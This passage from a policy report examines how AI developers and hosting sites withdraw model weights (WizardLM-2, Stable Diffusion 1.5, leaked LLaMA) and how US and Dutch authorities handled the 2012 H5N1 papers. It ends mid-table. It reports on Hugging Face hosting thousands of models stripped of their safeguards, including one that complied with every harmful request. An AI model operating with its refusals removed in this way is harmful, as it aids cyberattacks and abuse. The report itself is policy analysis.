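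As a public figure, Starbuck must also prove actual malice, which means that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Google argued that its warnings about accuracy ruled this out, and cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025 partly because of such warnings. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas she did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen. She thought Starbuck's letters might show that Google knew about the falsehoods and failed to correct them when it could.

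Starbuck also alleged that the chatbot had admitted to a deliberately engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not throw it out before discovery. In September, Calvert (2026) drew attention to it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* as a way of proving malice. Claims Journal (2026) noted that Adams had put off the questions that no court had faced before. One of these is whether an AI model's output can be defamatory at all. Google accepted that it can be, but only for the purposes of its motion.

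The ruling does not address copies that other people run. Following Starbuck's complaint, Adams described Gemma as a chatbot powered by Gemini and grouped all the tools as "Google AI". Two other recent cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google produces on its own servers and shows above its search results. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that a German court held Google liable for false claims in these summaries and that Google is contesting the ruling. In Illinois, a federal judge allowed part of a similar suit by the author James Keene to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reported that Keene now alleges the false statements continued long after he told Google about them.

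Adams's reasoning about malice would be harder to apply to a downloaded copy. If Blackburn complained to Google about a false answer in someone else's app, Google would know about the problem but couldn't correct that copy. She could argue that Google was at fault for releasing a model it knew would invent accusations, but that claim would be about the release rather than a particular statement. Google's terms make users "solely responsible" for what the model produces. This may protect Google from its users, but Blackburn never agreed to those terms, so they would not stop her from suing.

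The company that runs the app looks like an easier target. It chose the model, it shows the answer to the public, and it can add a filter once someone complains. If it keeps showing the accusation after a warning, it is in a similar position to the one Starbuck says Google was in. But Blackburn would have to find each company and complain to it separately, and she would probably never hear about a false answer on somebody's laptop.

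## Removing the weights themselves from a hosting site

After Meta closed Galactica's demo and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, anyone could still download the weights. A developer can also delete the download page, and the hosting site's staff can delete it without the developer's agreement. Microsoft researchers deleted the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, a few hours after releasing it. That August, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been online for nearly two years. In both cases, other people soon had copies on the same site.

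### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

A team at Microsoft Research Asia made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The team put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face in mid-April 2024 and deleted them within hours. On 16 April it apologised on X, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. The team wrote that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure and had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", which was toxicity testing. It said it was completing the test quickly.

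Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board checks whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. So the team withdrew WizardLM-2 because it was untested, without anyone having found it dangerous.

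404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model during those few hours and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which hosted open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its own servers and kept it there, labelled as an experimental model. The withdrawal also prompted a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed that the model was toxic and wanted it for that reason, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

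The team appears to have released this model under the Apache 2.0 licence. If so, anyone with a copy could lawfully repost it, alter it or charge for access. Apache 2.0 grants these rights irrevocably, so deleting the page would not have cancelled them. That would explain why OctoAI openly advertised its copy.

OctoAI also had its partner Vijil test the model with 9,900 prompts designed to draw out insults, threats, sexual content and other offensive text. WizardLM-2 passed an average of 98.33% across nine kinds of test, compared with 89.46% for the Mistral model it was built on. Both companies had something to sell, and this kind of test doesn't measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. But the deleted model did better on toxicity than the Mistral model, which stayed public throughout, so deleting it probably prevented little of the harm that the missed test was meant to detect.

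### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Runway's deletion

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had donated the computing for training, almost immediately requested a takedown, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page and asked both companies to explain their positions in public. Runway's chief executive replied that there was no breach and thanked Stability AI for the computing. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

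Someone in the same discussion quoted the licence for the weights, which gives everyone a "perpetual, worldwide" and "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the model, subject to its terms. Neither company could therefore revoke anyone's right to repost it.

The case for removing the model became much stronger in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, who wrote the report, wanted this older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion removed from all but the most obscure parts of the internet. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* quotes his proposal that "legitimate platforms" stop offering it for download.

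People were using the model to make new abuse images, and critics hoped that removing it would make this harder. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by AI safety experts campaigning for the removal, made a separate argument that even harmless use of the model revictimises the children whose images were in the training data. On that view, a company should stop distributing the model even if every abuser already has a copy.

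Runway deleted the page on 29 August 2024, about 22 months after the release. It called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, though Runway didn't mention it. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it was not the one that removed the model. When the campaigners had asked earlier why it hosted the model, its spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that the company does not tolerate child sexual abuse material and encourages people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion.

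The model remained publicly available throughout. On the day Runway deleted it, another hosting site, Civitai, still had it, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the campaigners that it would act only on evidence of misuse. By 7 September, nine days after the deletion, a different account had a copy on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face listing from November 2025 shows 2.36 million downloads for this copy. IEEE Spectrum had reported more than six million for the original in the month before its removal. If both numbers cover a month, as Hugging Face's counts usually do, downloads fell by more than half, though newer image generators could account for much of the drop.

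### LLaMA's leak and Meta's takedown notices

The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Meta had given them only to applicants who accepted non-commercial terms, and nobody had a licence to repost them. The leaker used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central download page to close.

Users also put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. One of these, Meta (2023), is dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. In it, Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and alleged that a GitHub project hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had copied the project on the site, and Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed its rights as the original did. GitHub accepted this and acted against all 403 repositories at once. A single request can thus remove hundreds of pages when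 they are on one site and the company has a legal claim.

By then LLaMA no longer needed a research laboratory's equipment. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, described one user running the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 processor and another running a smaller one on a MacBook. The article also noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers would obey Meta's rules. The Stanford group behind Alpaca, for example, held back its finished weights while it discussed them with Meta.

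A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended the strategy as balancing "responsibility and openness" (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) criticised Meta's vetting as minimal and asked how the company had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. They wrote that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

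### Hugging Face's rules and what it removes

Developers decided to withdraw in all of these cases, but hosting sites also have their own rules. Hugging Face has by far the most models to police. It holds more than three million, according to NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

Its content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* preserves the wording. The policy also bans all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to reduce the risk that others could use it to produce child abuse or pro-terror material. The company may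 also moderate kinds of content the policy doesn't list, because machine learning keeps raising new problems.

Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the user's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes milder options, such as lowering a model's visibility, asking its owner to make it private, and putting it behind an access request. Anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion on the model's page. The discussion makes the process transparent but may also advertise the model to people who want it.

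In a November 2026 article for the AI news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company applied these rules to cyberattacks. In early October, Hugging Face had removed a model that had been stripped of its safeguards and whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In July, however, the site had held more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, and many remained. Some of these were also advertised for attacks. The creator of the removed model still had others on the site, including another altered version of the same original, which users could download after accepting conditions.

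Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not the others. Earlier, in July 2025, Transformer had asked the company about tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and Tousignant encouraged people to report such content on the site or by email. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some of the models after receiving their addresses, but not all. A year later, a European watchdog tested nine of the site's top image tools and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

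The 6,500 models are about one in 460 of those on the site, so the company could plausibly review all of them. Deciding which ones break the rules is harder. People interviewed for Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) pointed out that a security researcher may need a model that doesn't refuse to discuss malware, and that the police may want one to simulate a terrorist attack. The policy's test is what the content was "designed" to do, and removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that someone designed it for break-ins.

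GitHub has a clearer position on security tools. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy permits dual-use material for research into malware and vulnerabilities, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face may be following a similar unwritten rule and removing only models whose names indicate a criminal purpose. An uploader could comply with such a rule by renaming the model. The rule would also not explain why other models advertised in the same way stayed up, so staff more likely act on the cases that come to their attention.

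Anthropic tested the original model from which the removed version was made and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A criminal with some skill could make an unrestricted version without help. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that making one is different from distributing the finished model to everyone.

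### What deletion still changes

Deleting a download page mostly stops casual visitors, such as someone who follows a link from an old tutorial, finds an error message and gives up. The effect is weaker for a famous model. In July 2025, aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum how to get access to Runway's deleted Stable Diffusion v1.5 page, and another user supplied the address of a copy (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Lowering a model's rank in search results can deter some of the same visitors without the excitement that followed WizardLM-2's removal.

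Users also lose a reason to trust the file. Runway's own page was good evidence that the weights came from Runway, but an account with an unfamiliar name could offer anything. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a page that copied the description of a real OpenAI release almost word for word and included a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. The page recorded 244,000 downloads before it came down, even though OpenAI's genuine page still existed. When a developer deletes the genuine page, users have less to compare a copy with, and careful companies are likely to choose another model.

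Deleting a model's page also ends the official supply of corrections. If the WizardLM-2 team had found a fault when it finished its test, people with copies could not have learned of it from an official download page. A developer that wants users to replace a faulty model may therefore do better to keep the page, replace the old file with a corrected one, and post a warning. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost little in this respect because Runway had stopped maintaining it.

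A business's right to keep using weights after their removal depends largely on the licence. A company can lawfully keep using a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the licence is irrevocable, although it may have to satisfy its own lawyers that the copy is genuine. A company that built a product on leaked LLaMA weights would have risked a lawsuit from Meta. Legal threats can still get weights taken down, at least when the distributor can be identified and contacted. Techyon reported in May 2026 that one such project, which distributed altered versions of Meta's later Llama models, had deleted all of them after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf.

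### Copies that survive deletion

People save many copies of popular models and convert them into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Among models without safeguards, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions for each original. Other people had made roughly 1,800 such versions of one producer's 192 models. These versions are spread over separate accounts and at least two hosting sites, so removing the original page leaves most of them in place. Scientific data can also survive deletion, as when a researcher recovered deleted coronavirus sequences from cloud storage.

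The paper found that software developers respond more to the convenient, repackaged versions of a model than to the number of original uploads. So a hosting site that removed the compressed copies along with the original would make the model harder to build into apps, although experts could convert it again.

Models removed from one site can also reappear on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised on Discord to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The notice period was fair to uploaders who wanted to keep their own work, but it also gave the archivists time to copy other people's models.

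Hosting sites could close that route by acting together, though people could still share the weights over BitTorrent or keep copies on their own hard drives. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR, in an article carried by Michigan Public, that he was working to keep it available in case Hugging Face and similar sites take down the altered models. Losing the download page is an inconvenience for people like him, who expect a deletion and have the skill to plan for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly recommends testing for the worst misuse before release, and research into tracing harmful models back to their origin after release.

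## The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012 and the attempt to publish without the details

Meta, Google, Microsoft and Runway all acted after other people had copies of their weights. In late 2011, the US government had a chance to act before publication, because scientific journals had received two papers on H5N1 bird flu but not yet published them. Its advisers recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the experimental details, and officials promised to look for a way to give the details to researchers who needed them. They never found one, and the journals published both papers with their methods and data in mid-2012.

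### Two manuscripts and a unanimous recommendation

H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people, and nearly everyone who has caught it had been in close contact with poultry. It often kills those it infects. By February 2013, WHO had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate may be lower, since people with mild infections may never see a doctor. In 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily from person to person.

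The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both made H5N1 viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study how influenza spreads in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal Science and Kawaoka his to the British journal Nature, so each paper had to cross a border before publication.

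Fouchier had already announced his result in September 2011, at an influenza conference in Malta. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he called part of it "very bad news" and that the talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic. According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), the White House's national security staff saw the two manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH. HHS then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which brings together scientists, lawyers and security specialists from outside the government. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

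The board could only advise and had no legal authority to stop or change the papers, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. HHS had no power over journals either, and had failed in 2005 to persuade one not to publish a paper on botulinum toxin.

On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board also recommended that the authors explain the purpose of the work, its possible benefits to public health, and the precautions they had taken. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members had voted for this.

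The board explained its reasoning in a statement of 31 January 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It thought everyone should know that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so that governments could prepare for a natural pandemic. But the details could help a hostile person, group or government make a similar virus, and the board feared a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. It judged that publishing everything would do more harm than good, and that publishing only the basic result would provide most of the benefit with much less of the risk. The board called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

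Some of the benefit depended on the details, because laboratories that monitor bird flu could use them to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government therefore said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing information to "all those responsible scientists who request it", Holtcamp reports. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the papers were due to appear in March 2012, which left officials about three months to produce such a plan.

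On 20 January, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year.

### The WHO meeting in Geneva

On 30 December 2011, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its member states had recently adopted. Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and receive some of the benefits of research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a country that had supplied virus samples might see secret results as a breach of the agreement and stop sending samples.

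WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers, journal representatives, NSABB chair Paul Keim, and officials from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under strict security, they read the full papers and the redacted versions. They then considered how controlled access would work. Someone would have to decide who qualified, send the withheld details securely, and make sure recipients kept them confidential.

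In their report, the participants called the practical problems of restricting access "insurmountable", especially that of sending the details to many groups around the world while keeping them secret. They also noted that the methods were already widely used, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what the journals had removed. The group reached a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information, although a system for restricting access might be needed in the future. They preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the work to the public.

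According to BioMed Central's *Transmissible H5N1* (2012), Keim still defended the December recommendation, although others at the meeting doubted that "need to know" access could work. The group was mostly influenza and public health experts, and WHO had asked them for practical solutions rather than a debate about wider social concerns. Their judgement that nobody could set up controlled access quickly therefore deserves more weight than their preference for publishing, which depended on how likely they thought an attack was.

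After the meeting, HHS said it still stood by the December advice but would consider what it had heard. NIH then asked both authors to submit revised papers to the board.

### The votes of March 2012

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature, and received a classified security briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

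NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The board favoured open publication by default, but would make an exception if someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near future, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met either condition.

| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
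|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the information soon? | No. The viruses in the revised papers did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, in Fouchier's case. His viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain. Kawaoka's less virulent virus was a smaller worry. |
| Would the details help health officials? | They might. Officials could use them to monitor animals and people, judge the risk from circulating strains, and plan vaccine stockpiles. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and looking for the laboratory changes could distract officials from more important ones. Monitoring was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. |
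| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might think the United States was holding back health information, and cooperate less. | Cooperation was essential, but the world was unlikely to get the full benefit of publication in the near term. |
| Had the researchers worked safely? | Yes, though experts should review the safety rules for viruses with greatly altered properties. | No separate finding |
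| Did the government need a way to share sensitive details with selected people? | Yes, urgently | Yes, urgently |

The main disagreement was about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (November 2012) says that one author, evidently Fouchier, clarified at the March meeting that the altered virus could kill ferrets when researchers gave it to them directly, but not when they caught it through the air. The majority could take this as evidence that it was not yet a pandemic virus. But the natural virus behaved the same way in ferrets, and it kills people, so the minority had grounds for treating the altered virus as equally dangerous.

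Fouchier's reported statements about how easily the virus would spread between people differed. Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September* describes him as announcing a virus that would probably spread between people as easily as seasonal flu. In early 2012 he said that it "does not spread yet like a pandemic or seasonal influenza virus". *Science* asked him about the contrast with his reported remarks in Malta, but he did not reply. Ferret experiments could not show how the virus would behave in people, and the board later acknowledged that its assessments rested on "informed but subjective judgments".

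The majority's point about laboratory safety is a weaker reason to publish than its others, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked carefully but another laboratory repeating their experiments might not. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that in December the board had feared that publishing the details would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses and make an accidental release more likely.

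Even the majority warned that Fouchier should not add any information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It was probably referring to a further result that Fouchier had described to the board but left out of his paper. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, mentioned such a result in a letter to NIH that leaked in April, and wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

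In the letter, Osterholm also accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to make the board reverse itself. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported the accusation, but it is hardly a neutral source because it came from the news service of CIDRAP, a research centre that Osterholm directs. NIH replied to his claims in writing. Ehrlich did not repeat the accusation but noted that the director of the NIH institute that had funded both studies took part in the March debate. She argued that an agency has a conflict of interest when advisers discuss publishing research it paid for, and that its role should be limited.

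Another board member, Kenneth Berns, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation for the reversal. The members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, but he said they had also "found out they couldn't make redaction work." There was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The November report supports his account. Members asked in March how the search for an access system was going, and officials told them they had not yet found one.

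This changed the board's options. In December its members had voted to publish the conclusions and share the details with selected people. By March they could recommend either publishing everything or keeping the details from almost everyone, including the laboratories that monitor bird flu. A member who still thought the details were dangerous could reasonably vote to publish. Kawaoka's paper won every vote, but six members voted against Fouchier's. The lack of an access system affected both papers equally, so those six evidently thought Fouchier's virus was more dangerous.

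In April the HHS Secretary and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the new advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins added that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law and that the Dutch government was still reviewing it. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The journal's editors had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favoured full publication.

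### Legal and administrative obstacles

According to the Congressional Research Service, controlled access would have required the government to define which information to restrict, find an organisation to store it, and decide how to judge applicants, including those who applied years later. The government would also have needed penalties for people who passed the details on and a lawful way to send the details abroad. HHS began to explore such a system but gave it up as infeasible for the two papers.

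Finding an organisation to control who received the details was especially hard because the case crossed borders. One of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so there was no authority "able and willing to decide on distribution", as Berns later wrote in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Any agency that took the job would have had to turn down some foreign scientists and answer for any leak, which may explain why none volunteered.

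American policy also had no category for research that was neither public nor secret. Under a presidential directive from 1985, the government leaves fundamental research unrestricted and uses classification in the rare cases where it must control the results. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls classification impractical for the H5N1 papers because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories. Classification would also have kept the results from most of the foreign health officials who were supposed to benefit, and the United States could not classify research that belonged to another country.

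Export-control law made the plan harder still. It restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, including information as well as equipment. Fundamental research is normally exempt because scientists publish and share it widely, but it can lose this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. An American scientist may then need a licence to send the details abroad. Explaining them to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export.

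If the journals had left out the details to protect the public, the law might have stopped American officials from sending them to the people who needed them. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that export controls would have kept the information from international health partners, including those working with WHO on pandemic flu. A health laboratory in Indonesia or Egypt would have had to wait for both a licence and approval from whoever ran the access system.

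A government with enough time could probably have overcome these obstacles. The Congressional Research Service thought sufficient federal investment might overcome them, since the government already stores restricted information and vets the scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens. A proposal in *The fight over flu* describes a possible international version. WHO, which already had a committee overseeing all research on smallpox virus, would appoint experts to approve the research and decide who could read the full papers. Approved readers would see them only on a screen, and a database would record who had read them and how they used the information.

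Such a system would have needed new legal safeguards, a budget and the agreement of many governments, including those that supplied virus samples. Officials had a few months to set it up for two papers that the journals wanted to publish. They started late because NIH, which had funded both projects, did not realise how sensitive the results were until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

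### Details already in other hands

A new agency or a change in the law could not have taken back what people already knew. Fouchier had presented his first results to a conference audience in Malta before anyone asked him to keep them quiet. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law in an interview that Fouchier later stopped discussing the disputed details.

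Drafts had also circulated among the journals, White House staff, health officials and board members, and the participants in Geneva had read them under guard. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the research, told Butler and Ledford that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified." He said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak online.

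Ebright only predicted that the papers would leak. The leaks Ehrlich describes were of the board's private discussions, and some were inaccurate. But although every board member had promised confidentiality, the public still learned from Osterholm's letter that Fouchier had an unpublished result. A worldwide access system would have had many more readers than the board had members, working under different laws and for different employers, so some leaks were likely.

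Still, the copies were much less of a problem here than they were for Stable Diffusion or Gemma. Dozens of people, or perhaps the low hundreds, had read the full manuscripts, and officials could have identified most of them. Many had professional reasons to keep quiet. People who had only heard a talk did not have the paper, just as people who use a model through a web page do not have its weights. The plan for controlled access collapsed before leaks could defeat it, because nobody would run it and there were legal obstacles.

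Even without leaks, redaction would have had a limited effect. The participants in Geneva thought that knowledgeable scientists could fill in the gaps themselves, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that even someone with the full paper would need further technical knowledge and skill to make the virus. Redaction would therefore have made the most difference to people who could follow a description of the experiments but could not have worked out the missing details themselves. It might also have slowed down the experts. By contrast, when Meta closed Galactica's demo, it mainly stopped people with no technical skill.

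Security officials were best placed to say how many dangerous people belonged to this middle group, but their briefing to the board was classified. The public record therefore doesn't show whether redaction would have prevented much harm if it had worked.

### The Dutch export licence

The American government could only ask the journals to hold back details, but the Dutch government found a law that let it stop Fouchier from sending his paper abroad. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no direct power to, according to Arms Control Law. They turned to a European regulation on exporting dual-use goods, civilian products that could also have military uses. The regulation covers information from applied research but exempts fundamental research.

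The lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2012), has published a record of a committee meeting on 8 March with three members of the government about the research. Around the same time, the health minister, Edith Schippers, said that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a permit. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported that Henk Bleker, who was responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could prevent publication by refusing a permit.

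The demand affected the American plan as well as the Dutch paper. Murdock and Koepsell (2014) write in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* that it delayed publication and complicated redaction. If journals had published only the conclusions, Fouchier might still have needed Dutch permission to send the rest to approved readers in the United States or Asia.

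Fouchier argued that his work was fundamental research and therefore exempt. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in April, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. Van der Bruggen thought Fouchier's position was inconsistent, because he had said on other occasions that the research was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines for it.

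Fouchier applied later that month after all. Parliament was due to vote on 26 April on a motion to lift the ban on publishing and exporting the research, but the motion's sponsor asked to postpone the vote, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012). CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported the next day that Bleker had granted the licence. Science published the paper in June.

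The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. On 20 September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. Fouchier said he was "stunned" by the ruling. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), the judges held that publishing without a licence would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would need a licence too.

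On 15 July 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem court's ruling. It reasoned that the Erasmus Medical Center had applied for a licence and received it, so the center had nothing to sue over and the Haarlem court should not have taken the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper.

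The Dutch government believed the outcome supported its approach. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed researchers still had to apply. A scientist who wanted a court to decide would have to sue before applying, or after a refusal, and might have to hold back the paper for years. Few scientists would do that, so the requirement can survive even though its legal basis is uncertain.

It is also unclear how far such a requirement extends. Van der Bruggen thought that, formally, a paper in a Dutch journal might not need a licence, even though people around the world could read it within minutes. He found it "a bit ridiculous" to imagine scientists getting a licence for every conference talk or email. Export law is better suited to physical goods than to findings that a scientist can share in conversation.

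### What became of controlled access

Both sides of the board had agreed in March that the government needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people. They expected more papers like Fouchier's very soon and urged officials to develop a system "expeditiously". In November the board reported that no such system existed, so anyone deciding how to distribute such research still had to choose between publishing it openly and restricting it severely, for example by classifying it.

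The NSABB made some progress on deciding which H5N1 research might need special treatment. It proposed asking whether the work produced a virus that could do substantial harm, whether the harm could come soon, whether vaccines and other defences were inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the results with little extra information or skill. A study might need restrictions even if it did not meet all four conditions. But the board left the design of an access system to international discussion, so an institution that used this test and found a paper too dangerous to publish still had no system for sharing it.

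Nature's editors announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from papers or limiting access to selected readers. Science's editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts, supported an international system for sharing withheld details with researchers who needed to know them. The handling of a sensitive paper could therefore depend on which journal it was submitted to.

In 2014, Ehrlich was still calling for a way to share restricted results with trusted researchers. She wanted a new presidential commission, with its own staff and budget, to replace the board and advise on restricted access, among other things. Four years later, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reported that American policy still offered no option between open publication and classification except export controls. Journals that received such papers almost always published them in full, usually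 after asking for more information about safety and security.

In February 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework, the first of several sets of funding rules, under which it would fund this kind of H5N1 experiment only if it expected the researchers to share their results broadly. Projects whose results would have to stay secret could no longer get HHS funding, so officials had less need to decide who should read such results. Controlled access was eventually used for other life-science findings, including through a tiered-access archive in 2025.

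## Other life-science findings that were published, withheld, deleted or put behind an application

Officials failed to arrange controlled access to the H5N1 papers in 2012, but a group of scientists later arranged it for their own study of how companies screen DNA orders, which the journal Science published in October 2025. A non-profit organisation keeps the study's sensitive data and code and gives them only to applicants it approves.

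Journals published the disputed reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the disputed synthesis of horsepox in full. Two Californian scientists withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin for over a year. An American archive deleted early coronavirus sequences at the request of researchers in Wuhan, and a scientist in Seattle found copies.

| Finding | What was at stake | Who decided, and on what authority | How long it took | What people could not get |
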